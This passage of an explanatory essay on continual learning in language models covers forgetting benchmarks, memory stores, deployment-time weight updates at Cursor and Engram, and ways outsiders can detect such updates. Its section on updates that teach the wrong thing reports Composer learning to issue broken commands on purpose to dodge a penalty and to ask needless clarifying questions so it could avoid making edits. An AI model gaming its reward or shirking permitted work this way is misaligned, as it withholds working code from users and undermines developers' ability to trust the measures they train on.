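| HotpotQA (questions across documents) | 57.7% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (questions across documents) | 40.3% | 80.3% | 88.7% |

The trained model did better on four of the five tests, but some of the margins are small. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the model's 3.3-point lead there amounts to five or six problems. On the fifth test, MATH, retrieval scored 5 points higher. Yao and colleagues suggest that seeing how someone solved a similar problem is especially useful in mathematics.

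Most of the training material also came from a different model, GPT-4o-mini, rather than the agent's own work. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote the material itself, the trained version scored 78.1% on HumanEval, slightly below retrieval, and 76.3% on HotpotQA, still above retrieval. Combining the two methods gave 86.6% and 83.3%. The combined system gets another round of attempts at problems the trained version failed, so some of its lead over that version may come from the extra tries.

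These results are good evidence that a model can apply lessons stored in its weights to new problems. Training on only 500 well-chosen examples was enough to score 81.7% on HumanEval. The results are weaker evidence on whether the same lesson is better stored in weights than in text, because one system stored lists of likely mistakes and the other stored worked solutions. A fairer comparison would give both systems the same lists, with one searching them and the other training on them.

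### Good notes transfer too

A transfer test can show that a system has done more than save answers, but not where it keeps what it has learned. In BabyAI, an agent with fixed weights gained 9 points on one task from lessons it had written during another. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on one collection of programming problems helped an agent with a different collection. A reader couldn't tell from the scores alone which system used notes.

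To find out whether an assistant's advantage on unfamiliar tasks depends on its notes, the tester has to combine the transfer test with a wipe test, which deletes the notes. If the advantage disappears, the assistant had still learned something general in Letta's sense.

In principle, the amount of transfer could also distinguish the two mechanisms in fields where Xu and colleagues' theorem applies. A tester could add more discounts to the retailer's list and see whether the frozen agent falls behind the trained one. But this test would work only where models are bad at finding or applying the house rule.

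If an agent shows no transfer, the tasks may have less in common than the tester thought. If a good handwritten note raises the agent's score, the tasks did share something useful.

### Using a lesson when nothing prompts it

Learning stored in a model's weights might have a clearer advantage over external memory when a task gives no hint that an old lesson applies. External memory helps only if something prompts the system to search it. Suppose a customer mentions in March that her office has moved to Lisbon. In June, a colleague asks the assistant to book a call with her for 9 a.m. her time. The request doesn't mention Lisbon or the move, so a search for similar wording may miss the note.

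*ImprintBench*, the benchmark introduced in *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, tests this ability, called implicit relevance in the paper. It also tests whether systems can combine new facts with old knowledge, replace outdated beliefs, follow indirect references and recognize what they don't know. Its material comes from news events, changes to open-source programming interfaces, and users' changing personal histories. Both retrieval-based and training-based systems failed in systematic ways, so putting information into weights doesn't guarantee that a model will use it when it is relevant.

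*IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for retrieval. Each of its 300 items is a single conversation of about 500 tokens, so everything the model needs is already in its context. The model first encounters a rule or an experience, then some distracting material, then a new task with no reminder. Only its first attempt counts. In one type of item, a diagnostic tool fails every time a user asks for diagnostics. After some unrelated questions, the user asks for diagnostics on another server. A model that has learned from the failures should choose a different tool or give a warning.

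The best of 17 models, DeepSeek-R1, scored 65.3% overall, while five doctoral students got everything right. Models did much worse at suppressing a habit (17.6%) than at adopting a preference (75.0%). The overall score probably understates their ability, because a third of it measures how strongly an earlier theme influences the model's later writing. On that scale, anything from 45 to 60 already counts as a strong influence, so averaging it with percentages of correct answers lowers the total. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

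Adding a memory store gave uneven results. Qin and colleagues wrote the essential information into Mem0 by hand, so the system couldn't fail by saving the wrong thing. On items that required learning from bad experiences, a small Qwen model improved from 35.7% to 76.0%, while DeepSeek-R1 improved only from 69.7% to 70.0%. DeepSeek-R1's score for following newly learned procedures also rose only slightly, from 76.3% to 77.0%. It had the relevant experience in its context for both kinds of item, but still didn't act on that experience in nearly a quarter of the procedures.

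## Are old skills kept as new ones are learned?

A firm also needs to know whether an assistant that learned to handle refunds in January can still do so in June, after months of work on invoices and contracts. The tester has to test the assistant on refunds again, because tests on current or unfamiliar tasks won't show whether it has kept the skill.

### A table of scores

The usual method is to test every task after every stage of learning. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) defined the table of scores for neural networks that train on one task after another, but it works just as well for an assistant that keeps notes. Suppose an assistant learns three kinds of work in turn and gets these percentages right:

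| Tested after learning | Refunds | Invoices | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| Refunds | 80 | 25 | 25 |
| Invoices | 70 | 75 | 35 |
| Contracts | 60 | 77 | 85 |

Backward transfer is the effect of later experience on tasks learned earlier. For each earlier task, the tester takes the final score, subtracts the score from just after the assistant learned that task, and averages the results:

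[(60 − 80) + (77 − 75)] / 2 = −9

Contracts are left out of this average because the assistant learned no task after them. The result is negative because the assistant forgot more than it gained on old work, but the average alone doesn't show that it lost 20 points on refunds and improved slightly on invoices. The same table also gives an average forward transfer of 7.5 points, since the assistant had improved by 5 points on invoices and 10 on contracts before it practised either.

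Backward transfer, the final score on a task minus the score just after learning it, can miss a loss. If an assistant scores 60 just after learning a task, 80 a stage later and 65 at the end, its backward transfer is +5, although it can no longer do some of what it could do at its best. In *Is One Score Enough?*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore also measure forgetting, which is the best earlier score minus the final one, or 15 in this example.

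### Forgetting nothing by learning nothing

An assistant that learned nothing from its training would score 30, 20 and 25 in every row of the table. Its backward transfer would be zero, better than the −9 of the assistant that learned, but its final average score would be 25 instead of 74. Whenever testers report retention, they should therefore also report how much the system learned.

A method can appear to forget less because it learned less. Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Remain but Access Fails*, trained Qwen3-8B on five families of skills in turn. In one training order, backward transfer (the average change in score on earlier families by the end of training) was −19 points for Learning without Forgetting and −69 for O-LoRA. Both methods finished with a score of zero on all four earlier families. Learning without Forgetting lost fewer points because it had averaged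 only 19% on those families just after training on them, compared with 69% for O-LoRA.

Averaging old and new scores doesn't solve the problem either. Qiu and colleagues took a model that had learned one family and trained it on the next at different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. At one very low rate, the model kept 78% on the old family and scored zero on the new one. At a higher rate, it scored 77% on the new family and zero on the old one. The model that had learned nothing new had the slightly higher average, 39.1% compared with 38.4%.

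### Eight ways to update one model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight methods on its four kinds of change, mostly with Qwen3-8B. It tests them on earlier and later stages throughout training.

| Method | What it updates |
|---|---|
| GEPA | Rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best |
| ACE | Edits a written playbook |
| SFT | Trains the weights on correct answers |
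| SDFT | Trains the weights while holding the model close to its own previous version |
| GRPO | Trains the weights on rewards for the model's own attempts |
| SDPO | Trains the weights on pairs of the model's better and worse answers |
| Cartridges | Trains a block of internal numbers that the model loads before each question |
| In-place TTT | Adjusts some weights while reading each input, then resets them |

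The model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then to answer biology questions, with 500 training examples for each of these unrelated subjects. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40% during the finance stage and lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage, even though no weights changed. ACE also improved and then declined, but was slightly more stable.

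GEPA forgets because it starts each stage with the instructions from the last one and keeps whatever edits help with the current subject. It isn't rewarded for preserving the advice on finance. The scoring may exaggerate the loss, since each subject required a different format and an answer in the wrong format scores zero. Instructions rewritten for biology could therefore cause a financial answer to score zero even though the model had calculated it correctly.

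SDFT was the only method to finish at or above its starting level in all three subjects. SDPO finished above its starting level in finance and biology. Cartridges and In-place TTT mostly stayed flat or got worse.

With the monthly copies of Wikipedia, the model trained on facts that had changed, and the researchers also tested it on 50 that had stayed the same. SDFT, the best at retaining subjects, seemed one of the worst here, because its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, a loss of seven or eight questions. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO learned some new facts without its score on the unchanged ones falling.

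SDFT's apparent forgetting depended on how the researchers built the test. Many of the "changed facts" were cosmetic edits, such as a reordered list, so the researchers removed them, gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, and reran the experiment. SDFT's score on unchanged facts then stayed level, but SDFT didn't learn the new facts either. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 on the last month's changed facts, with SDPO up from 0.17. Because the rerun changed both the training data and the scoring, it doesn't show which caused the earlier fall in SDFT's score.

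In one test, the model predicted from companies' annual reports whether their share prices would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on 2015 to 2020 in order, and its accuracy started at about 50%, which is chance. With SDFT, accuracy stayed at about 50% on past years and rose to about 62% on future years. Cartridges scored between 55% and 58% throughout. GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on future years. GEPA had filled its instructions with general advice about reading financial reports, which didn't help with the following year.

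SDFT's score on past years stayed flat at 50%, which is chance on a two-way choice. The model showed no skill that it could lose, so the flat score is not evidence of retention. The 62% is more interesting but uncertain, because each year had only 50 test filings, which gives a single year's score a standard error of about 7 points.

The researchers tested only two methods on chains of actions in web applications, where each step depends on earlier ones. With an ACE playbook, the larger Qwen3-32B completed 46.5% of three-step chains, up from 32.4% without one. Qwen3-8B completed none without training and 40.0% after training on successful attempts, most of which the larger model had made. Both methods helped at every chain length, but even the trained model completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

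These improvements are useful, but they don't show whether old skills were kept, because the researchers didn't retest those skills after teaching new ones. The ACE result also lacks a separate set of test tasks. The other three comparisons all used one small model and short tests, so they don't support a firm ranking of the eight methods.

### Memory stores can lose skills too

GEPA and ACE change only text and leave the model's weights fixed. Other systems with fixed weights also get worse at old work. An agent can write a misleading lesson, delete a useful one, or lose track of old notes.

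Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, started with 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve every time without memory. The system was then given the correct solutions and wrote lessons about the same puzzles, revising the lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved only 52.6% of the puzzles when using the lessons.

Some later decline is likely when puzzles are chosen because a model has just solved them. But when the system wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, GPT-5.4 still solved every one after 50 rounds, so repeatedly rewriting the lessons probably caused the decline. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from catastrophic forgetting because the tasks never changed. The lessons became distorted as the system merged different kinds of puzzle and turned narrow rules into general ones.

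They also gave a programming agent full control over its notes during a longer series of puzzles. The table gives its accuracy with four models.

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Any uneven curve will fall after its highest point, so it is more informative to compare each model's results with and without memory. By the end, two models did worse with memory than without it, one did the same and one did better. In a related experiment, agents did better when they could keep raw records of solved puzzles than when they had to condense everything into lessons. But in Hu, Long and Wang's tests, raw records misled the agent on new tasks, so a firm may need both raw records and lessons.

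Other studies find smaller or more gradual losses. Dong and colleagues tested several memory methods with fixed models and found that forgetting generally increased as more updates followed a task. One method showed the model only its most recent tasks, so older experience eventually dropped out of the context. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss of 2.3 percentage points on old tasks when an agent updated its memory for new ones. Protecting entries that had proved useful reduced the loss to 0.7 points. In another of the paper's experiments, an agent could store only a limited number of skills and deleted the least used to make space, so it gradually lost its geometry skills while working on number theory.

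### Lost skills and lost access

A low score on an old task can mean that the system has lost the skill, or that it has the skill but fails to use it. If the system keeps what it learns as notes, the tester can check them to find out which. Suppose an assistant that used to handle refunds correctly starts getting them wrong. If the refund procedure is still in its notes, and the assistant handles refunds correctly when someone pastes the procedure into the context, then the search failed to retrieve it. If the assistant has overwritten the procedure, it has lost the skill.

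Nobody can read a skill in a model's weights this way, so researchers need indirect tests. Qiu and colleagues tested a model on the 100 skills in their five skill families. For each request, such as to pay an electricity bill and then attend an online meeting, the model had to write a plan that named the right skills, filled in their details and linked them in order. The model had no list or description of the skills, and a plan counted only if it matched the correct one exactly.

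After training on language and speech skills, the model wrote 77% of those plans correctly with supervised fine-tuning and 84% with reinforcement learning. Within eight steps of training on the next family, both versions scored zero on the old skills. SKILL0, which phases out written skills, took a little longer to reach zero.

Qiu and colleagues then took a model that failed all 408 of the old requests and gave it the exact name of each skill needed. It got 69.85% of the plans right, although the names gave no steps and no details from the request. It got 6.86% right when given the name of a wrong skill from the same family, and none right when given a description of the right skill, random text or a general instruction. They conclude that the model still had the skills but could no longer match a request to the right one.

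There is good evidence that the later training didn't erase everything the model had learned about these skills. The original Qwen3-8B, which had never trained on them, usually picked the right skill when given its name but got none of the 408 plans completely right.

It is less clear that the whole skill survived. The exact skill name is part of the answer, so supplying it gives the model part of the answer. If the model had only needed a reminder of which skill to use, a description should have helped as well, so it may have forgotten the names themselves. The original model also scored 70.10% on these requests when it had both the skill names and the names of the details to fill in. The surviving knowledge may therefore have been mostly of which details go with each skill and how to set them out.

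The surviving part of the old skill also declined. Over the first 20 steps of new training, the score with names supplied fell from about 77% to 59% with supervised fine-tuning and from 85% to 58% with reinforcement learning. Results for SKILL0 varied widely between runs. In one run, supplying names stopped raising the score within 20 steps, while in another the model still scored 83% with names after 126 steps.

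By the end of all five families, three methods designed to limit forgetting scored zero on every earlier family in the closed-book test. Supplying the names revealed large differences between them:

| Method | Daily life | Language and speech | Retrieval and understanding | Vision and documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without Forgetting | 1% | 58% | 0% | 74% |
| EWC | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
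| O-LoRA | 1% | 81% | 70% | 72% |

A developer might be able to repair the O-LoRA model by teaching it when to use its old skills, but would probably have to retrain much of the EWC model.

Experiments in which the help contains none of the answer give stronger evidence that a model can keep what it seems to have lost. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

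The researchers next retrained the model briefly on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy recovered to nearly 100% at the 150-step point, and to 96% even after all the training on new people. Because the retraining didn't include the tested facts, they must still have been in the model's weights.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how this can happen. A language model gives each possible answer a score and favours the highest. Suppose a model is asked for someone's hometown and correctly answers Boston, which it scores at 5, over Lyon, which it scores at 3. If new training uses only answers from a group of cities that includes Lyon but not Boston, it may add 4 to the score of every city in that group, whatever the question. Lyon then scores 7, and the model answers Lyon. The model can still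 distinguish Boston from the other cities it knew before, and subtracting 4 from the scores of the favoured group restores the right answer.

The paper's small models lost old facts and then partly recovered them while training continued on new facts alone. Subtracting the shift shared across facts removed the sudden collapse, but a slower decline remained as changes specific to each fact accumulated. The paper uses the term "catastrophic forgetting" only for this slower decline.

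A similar pattern appeared in OLMo 2 1B, a model that had trained on ordinary text. Its old facts came back without help when it learned facts about invented people, but not when it learned which companies make certain real products. In both cases, the researchers restored most of the old facts by removing one direction of change from each weight update, while removing a random direction made no difference. This supports the idea that the model loses access to old facts rather than losing the facts themselves, at least in one small model, but a procedure with several steps may not survive as well.

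An assistant may get a refund wrong because it has lost the skill or because it can no longer access it. The customer won't care which, but the fix differs, because restoring access may take a short round of training, while a lost skill has to be taught again. Before concluding that a skill survived because the model can perform it with help, a tester should give the same help to a model that never learned it. If that model does equally well, the help alone was probably enough.

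### Keeping skills in separate adapters

Qiu and colleagues used their findings to build Factorized Skill Memory. It trains a new adapter for each family of skills and then freezes it, so later training can't change it. A small text classifier selects which adapter to attach for each request. The classifier learns about each new family as it arrives and doesn't keep old requests.

The system averaged 65.95% over the five families in two orders. The next-best method that used no old examples averaged about 14 points less. A method that kept 100 training examples from each earlier family and mixed them into later training did slightly better than the system, at about 68%. The system's backward transfer was −3.7 in one order and −5.1 in the other.

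The system's adapters can't forget, so the remaining losses came from choosing the wrong adapter. The classifier that made this choice was always right with one adapter and right 93.38% of the time with five. If it had always been right, the average score would have been 71.76%. The system avoided overwriting old skills but sometimes failed to retrieve the right one, which is a familiar problem with memory stores.

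Like gain and transfer scores, retention scores don't show an outsider where an assistant keeps its experience. A firm can't infer from forgetting that someone has retrained the assistant, or from the survival of old skills that they are in its notes.

Weight updates can also preserve old skills without a separate adapter for each family. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that a model forgets much less if its new training includes text it generated before that training began, as a substitute for the original data. This works only if the model has enough capacity for both old and new material. Most of the experiments used very small models learning one new task.

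Separate adapters avoid that competition for space, and the five that Qiu and colleagues used added less than 1% to the size of the model. But the researchers had already sorted the skills into families, whereas a working assistant may get a refund request, a contract and an invoice, unsorted, in the same hour. Freezing an old adapter also stops it from benefiting from later training.

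## Do the weights change during deployment, and can outsiders tell?

A firm could also try to find out directly whether its assistant's weights have changed, instead of inferring it from scores. The relevant change is a deployment-time weight update, which is a lasting change to weights or adapters based on experience gathered while the system is in use. Companies also use "updating" and "training" for other kinds of changes, and some deployment-time weight updates wouldn't help an assistant remember what one customer taught it.

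### Five things called updating

Suppose a clerk tells a firm's AI assistant on Monday that invoices above $5,000 need two signatures. The assistant saves no notes, so it can follow the rule in a new session on Tuesday only if its weights have changed.

A new model release probably wouldn't help. Cursor, which makes programming software, built its model Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, the same open model it had used for Composer 2. It trained the new version on harder tasks and worked on how the model communicates. Such changes persist, but they mostly reflect what the developer set out to teach, which is unlikely to include a clerk's remark about invoices.

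A developer might also retrain a model every few months on users' chats, as OpenAI may do with chats from personal accounts whose users allow it. The clerk's remark could then affect the weights, but only months later and mixed with many other people's remarks. Training every few hours would shorten the wait, but the remark would still be mixed with the others. The model is more likely to learn the rule if the developer trains a separate adapter for each firm, because each adapter needs to fit only that firm's experience.

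A model can adjust some of its weights while it reads, which researchers call test-time training. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* presents one such method, which uses the context as training data. Some designs, such as In-place TTT, reset the weights after each input, so the changes don't carry over to the next session.

| What happens | Does the change last? | Whose experience it carries |
|---|---|---|
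| The developer releases a new model | Yes | Mostly whatever the developer chose to train on |
| The developer retrains a model on users' chats from time to time | Yes | Many users', mixed together |
| The developer trains one shared model every few hours | Yes | Many users', mixed together |
| The developer trains an adapter for one user or firm | Yes, while the adapter is attached | That user's or firm's |
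| The model adjusts its weights while reading, then resets them | No | Only what is in the current input |

Retraining on chats, frequent shared training and separate adapters all count as deployment-time weight updates. A release counts only if the developer trained it partly on experience from customers' use. Test-time training with a reset doesn't count, although the weights do change until the reset.

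### One model for everyone, every five hours

Cursor trains on its users' work more often than most companies release models. It began with Tab, its code-completion model, and then applied a similar method to Composer, which edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor gives users a version of the model, records how they respond, and turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights, then runs its own tests to check that nothing has become much worse. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could release as many as 144 versions in a 30-day month.

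Cursor has a technical reason to hurry. Users' reactions are a noisy signal, and they are most useful for training the version of the model that users were reacting to. Training on reactions to a much older version would increase the risk of pushing some behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions over the same period. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often, and response times fell by 10.3%. A run of easy tasks can't explain these differences because it would affect both groups, though it could explain a rising learning curve. The improvement is modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't report margins of error or how many updates it took.

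These updates reflect very little of any one person's experience. If a programmer produces 100,000 tokens in a morning and the batch contains 2 billion, her work is 0.005% of the batch. A complaint that thousands of users share can change the model, but her preference for short function names almost certainly can't. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, which would bring Composer closer to what Patel wants from an assistant that learns on the job.

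### A model for each firm

The startup Engram plans to give every customer its own trained memory. When it launched in June with $98 million in funding, Engram (2026) promised that its AI "gets smarter the more you use it". The company makes a stronger claim on its website, that its models are "always training", as an interviewer points out in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Sequoia is one of Engram's investors.

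Engram co-founder Jessy Lin said the company wants to build new tasks and circumstances into a model's weights as deeply as what the model learned in its original training. Engram trains a separate model for each team on the team's documents, conversations and feedback, often by adding adapters. This requires access to the model's weights, so open models are the easiest to use.

"Always training" seems to describe Engram's aim better than its current products. Neither the interview nor the launch announcement specifies how often a customer's model changes. The document software company Notion is testing Engram's models. AI Engineer's *Engram* describes Engram's work with Microsoft 365 as a pilot.

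The published results are also more about cost than improvement. Notion co-founder Simon Last says that Engram's models approach the quality of leading models while using about a tenth of the tokens. That could save a firm a lot of money, but one round of training before the firm's first question could save as much. To show that its models improve with use, Engram could test a customer's January and June models on the same new tasks.

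In its research with Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, Engram combines trained weights with structured notes and document search. Engram's chief executive, Dan Biderman, compares such notes to sticky notes, which are worth keeping even though a person also remembers some of the previous day. He thinks a model probably shouldn't internalize last year's hotel room number but might usefully internalize a password it will need for years. He calls the general question of where to draw the line "an unsolved problem".

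The mixture makes Engram hard to classify from outside. Lin counts prefixes among the company's adapters. A prefix is a block of trained numbers placed before the context, much like the soft prompts that had to count as a store in a wipe test. Two customers could both have "trained memory" even though only one has an adapter that acts on the model's own layers.

### Google's sleep framework

In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described large language models as "largely static" once developers deploy them. This general description leaves room for occasional retraining. It also fits Amodei's statement in February that Anthropic was still working on a single model that learns on the job.

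Google's researchers want models to alternate between a waking phase, when they take in new material, and a sleep phase, when they consolidate it. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, start from a design in which some blocks of weights update often and others rarely. The fast blocks pick up new material quickly but soon overwrite it. Sleep therefore comes just before a fast block updates, and has four steps:

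1. The system calculates the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It switches on a small set of unused weights in the next, slower block.
3. It trains only those weights, until the model with the new fast block responds much as the old model did.
4. It applies the fast block's update and clears any extra weights the fast block gained in earlier sleeps, so that it can use them again.

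If the fast block updates every 1,000 steps and the slower one every 10,000, the system consolidates ten times before the slower block's own update. Older weights in the slower block stay frozen during consolidation, which protects the information they store.

In a second stage, which the paper calls dreaming, the model writes practice material about what it has read. The system keeps the pieces that would change the weights most, along with a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. The model earns a reward when a copy does better on the task, so it gradually learns to write more useful material.

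Behrouz and colleagues tested the full method on closed-book questions about short passages, which the model couldn't consult while it answered. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on one passage or on 200.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training data | 46.7% | 43.2% |
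| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the gain depended on the practice material. With one passage, the full method scored 17 points above the untrained model, and removing dreaming eliminated 13 of those points. Its 3-point lead over SEAL in the test with 200 passages is less impressive, since it amounts to about 29 of 974 questions.

Consolidation without dreaming raised Qwen3-8B's score on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition from 73.8% to 79.2%, while the best rival method reached 76.6%. On a set of visual puzzles, the full method succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 72.5% for SEAL, but the test had only eight puzzles.

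The paper describes experiments on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, not a product in use. The results are encouraging for consolidation in small models under controlled conditions, but they don't show that a model could spend every night for a year consolidating whatever its users had told it that day.

### When an update teaches the wrong thing

A model's weights can change with little or no improvement in what it can do. Plain fine-tuning on 200 passages raised the score from 31.9% to 32.0%, or about one more correct answer out of 974. Open-SFT also changed a model's weights on SE-Bench, but the model still couldn't use any new function names.

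Morris (2026), a researcher at Engram, describes a more extreme case in *Scaling Compute on Context*. A model trained on companies' financial reports until it can predict their text almost perfectly "basically collapses" when it has to write something itself, and it can answer a question only if the training data contained that question with its answer. Training a model on questions and answers about the documents works better, but Morris says Engram's early results levelled off however much the company trained.

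An update can also teach a model something its users don't want. Cursor at first threw away examples in which Composer called a tool with an invalid command. Training therefore taught Composer to issue broken commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. In another case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

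In both cases Composer had learned from experience and retained what it learned. It had even improved on the measure Cursor was training on. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use than in a simulated test, because people who need working code complain. That seems right for tricks that annoy users at once, but it is less reassuring about habits that please users now and cause trouble months later, such as writing code that works but is hard to maintain.

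So a weight update doesn't prove useful learning, even to people who think learning has to change the model, because they also expect the change to help with new tasks. The other two views don't require an update. People who hold either one would say the clerk's assistant had learned if it had saved a note about the two signatures and followed it on Tuesday. Cursor's kind of training would meet the stricter definition, but the assistant would probably still approve large invoices with one signature.

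### What an outsider can check

The model's name or version number is the easiest thing to check. A new name usually means new weights, but it doesn't show that they came from users' experience. The weights can also change while the name stays the same. Cursor delivers new versions of Composer through Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model, so a user could work with dozens of versions in two weeks without seeing a different label. A company could also attach a new adapter to a model without renaming it. A version number is good evidence only if the company promises to change it whenever any weights or adapters change.

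A tester can also ask the same questions every week and look for changes in the answers. The tester should use a new account with memory and web search switched off, and ask each question many times, because a model's answers can vary even when its weights don't change. A real shift in the answers could still come from the harness. For example, if the company rewrites the hidden instructions that go into every context, the assistant may suddenly become more cautious even though its weights are the same.

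Small improvements are easy to miss. Suppose 80% of Composer's edits had stayed in users' code before Cursor's training. A proportional rise of 2.28% would make that 81.8%. A tester would need about 7,300 tasks on each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, and might have only five hours before the next version arrived. A hundred questions asked each week would catch a large change in behaviour but would probably miss one this small.

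Questions about recent events are more sensitive to new knowledge. If an assistant without web access starts to answer questions about last month's election correctly, someone has given it new information in its weights or in its hidden instructions. But these questions can't detect a new habit, such as asking for clarification too often. A company that trains on users' chats might also train on the test questions, so the tester should keep a few unused.

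A tester can also check whether the assistant uses what one user taught it when answering another. The tester could tell the assistant in one account that an invented company, Brellworth, closes on Wednesdays, then ask about Brellworth's opening hours from an unrelated account some weeks later. A correct answer would be strong evidence that information had passed between the accounts, although a memory store shared by mistake could have the same effect. Such a leak would also be alarming, since it could expose a real company's secrets in the same way.

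A wrong answer would be much weaker evidence than a right one. Cursor rewards Composer based on what users do with its edits, and that training is unlikely to teach it Brellworth's hours. In a system like Engram's, each customer has a separate model, so a lesson shouldn't reach another customer however well the model has learned it. The tester could instead try two colleagues at the same firm, but their accounts may share stored notes as well as an adapter. The tester would then need a wipe test to tell whether a right answer came from the notes or the adapter.

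Company documentation can reveal more than any of these experiments. Asking questions could not have shown outsiders that Cursor trains on billions of tokens at a time, or that a flaw in its rewards had taught Composer to issue broken commands. But documentation can lag behind a product that changes every week, and readers can't tell from a statement that a company "may" train on chats whether or when it has.

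Product pages may also describe several mechanisms together. Harvey tells lawyers that the more they use its product, "the less you have to explain", because it remembers choices such as a firm's citation style. The same announcement introduces Harvey's first model trained for legal reasoning and a plan to build specialized models around organizations' own legal work. A customer could easily credit the trained model with something the memory feature does. It is safer to ask the company which weights change, how often and on whose data, and whether the customer can go back to an earlier version.

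### Reading the update itself

Someone who has a model's weights from before and after an update can subtract one set from the other to see that they differ. But the difference is a long list of numbers, which doesn't show what the model learned. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) tried to turn such lists into plain descriptions.

The researchers first made thousands of updates with known contents, each by training a copy of Qwen3-14B on questions and answers about a single fact or habit. For facts, they kept only those the model could answer questions about after training but not before, so if an update couldn't be read, the reason wasn't that the model had never learned the fact.

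They then trained another copy of the model, the Reader, to describe the updates. They temporarily added each update to the Reader's weights and asked a general question, such as what knowledge had just changed, without hinting at the subject. Some updates were empty or random, and for those the Reader had to learn to answer that there was nothing to report.

The Reader had 100 tries at describing each update it hadn't seen before. Another language model judged at least one description to be right for 2% of the facts and 16% of the habits. Even these low figures overstate how useful the method would be in practice, because an inspector with 100 descriptions wouldn't know which one to believe.

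The Reader did pick up something specific to each update. On average, it gave the words of the correct description about 13% more probability with the matching update attached than with another update of the same type. At least some of the information can therefore be recovered from the update. Chen and colleagues also used the Reader to choose small edits to the original model. One set, chosen from a description of the desired behaviour, raised the model's score on a tool-use test from 41.7% to 44.6%.

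Real updates would be harder to interpret than these test updates, which each held one fact or habit. One of Cursor's updates combines the reactions of a great many programmers. The method also requires the update itself, which a customer who only uses the product never gets. The safety inspectors Patel has in mind for models that keep learning after release might one day use it, if companies gave them the weights from before and after each change.
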